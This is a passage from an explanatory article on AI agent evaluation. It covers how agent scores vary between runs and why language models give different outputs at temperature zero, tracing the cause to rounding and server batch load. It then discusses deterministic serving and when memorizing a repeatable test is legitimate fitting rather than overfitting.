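An agent's overall score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100 over five runs, but on 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

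A language model used as a grader adds variation to the scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) isolated this variation by having the grader score the same recorded runs three times. The scores had standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.95 points, about the same as when the agents were rerun.

### Models that vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same answer, as the same moves produce the same result in a deterministic game.

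Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that language models often give different answers to identical requests in practice. The lab sent the same request to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, according to msuiche in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens.

The differences begin with rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result slightly. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects that order. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that the main cause of the differences is the changing load on the server, so an answer can depend on how many other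 people are using the service.

A rounding difference this small can change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the numerical variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. How often answers differ also depends on the model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9 percent with llama3.1-8b.

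Small differences can grow when a model acts as an agent, because each action changes what it sees next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero on the same bug in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens matched, but then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched a single file put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other fixed the bug.

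Setting the temperature to zero did not make scores on the whole benchmark steadier. For one agent, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. DeepSWE-preview with a simpler scaffold solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at its usual temperature but only 20.4 percent at zero, so testing it at zero understated its usual performance.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. The model's success rate was still close to 96 percent in all three runs, so answers can vary without changing the overall score much.

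This variation complicates the checks above. If a language model agent's score falls after a small change to the task, the drop may be no larger than the ordinary difference between runs, so the tester should also rerun the unchanged task several times.

Servers can be made to repeat exactly, but this slows them down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the SGLang serving software whose results don't depend on batch size, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. It also lets users set a seed for each request, so even answers at higher temperatures are reproducible. This helps with tracking down errors, but it can bring back the problem of the 31 starts. If the task is also repeatable and the tester reuses the same seeds, ten runs will be identical and their scores will have a standard deviation of zero.

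### When the real task repeats too

Some real tasks are nearly as repetitive as an Atari game. A robot arm that moves identical parts between two fixed trays has little need to improvise, and a memorized movement may be faster and easier to inspect. One could argue that a repeatable test is realistic for such a machine and that memorization is not a flaw.

Whiteson and colleagues accept the core of this argument. They use "fitting" to mean specializing an algorithm for its target distribution, and "overfitting" to mean specializing it for the test in a way that hurts performance on the target. They consider fitting always desirable, and memorizing a situation counts as fitting if the arm will only face that one. They add that when the target is a single environment, there may be nothing to learn, and ordinary planning could find the solution.

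Few benchmarks stand in for a deployment that repeats exactly. People care about a Freeway score because they take it as a sign of broader ability, not because they need an agent that can play from one particular frame. A developer who defends memorization should therefore be able to identify a deployment where the agent will face the same repeated conditions.

The deployment also has to repeat as precisely as the policy requires. The Khepera controller that relied on exact 90-degree turns failed on the real robot. For the arm, an engineer could measure how much the parts' position and timing vary over a few thousand cycles, then test the memorized movement across that range.

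Rare exceptions need a separate test. If one part in a thousand arrives out of place and the arm moves 10,000 parts a day, about ten of them will be misplaced. A perfect score with every part in its usual place doesn't measure how the arm will handle those ten.
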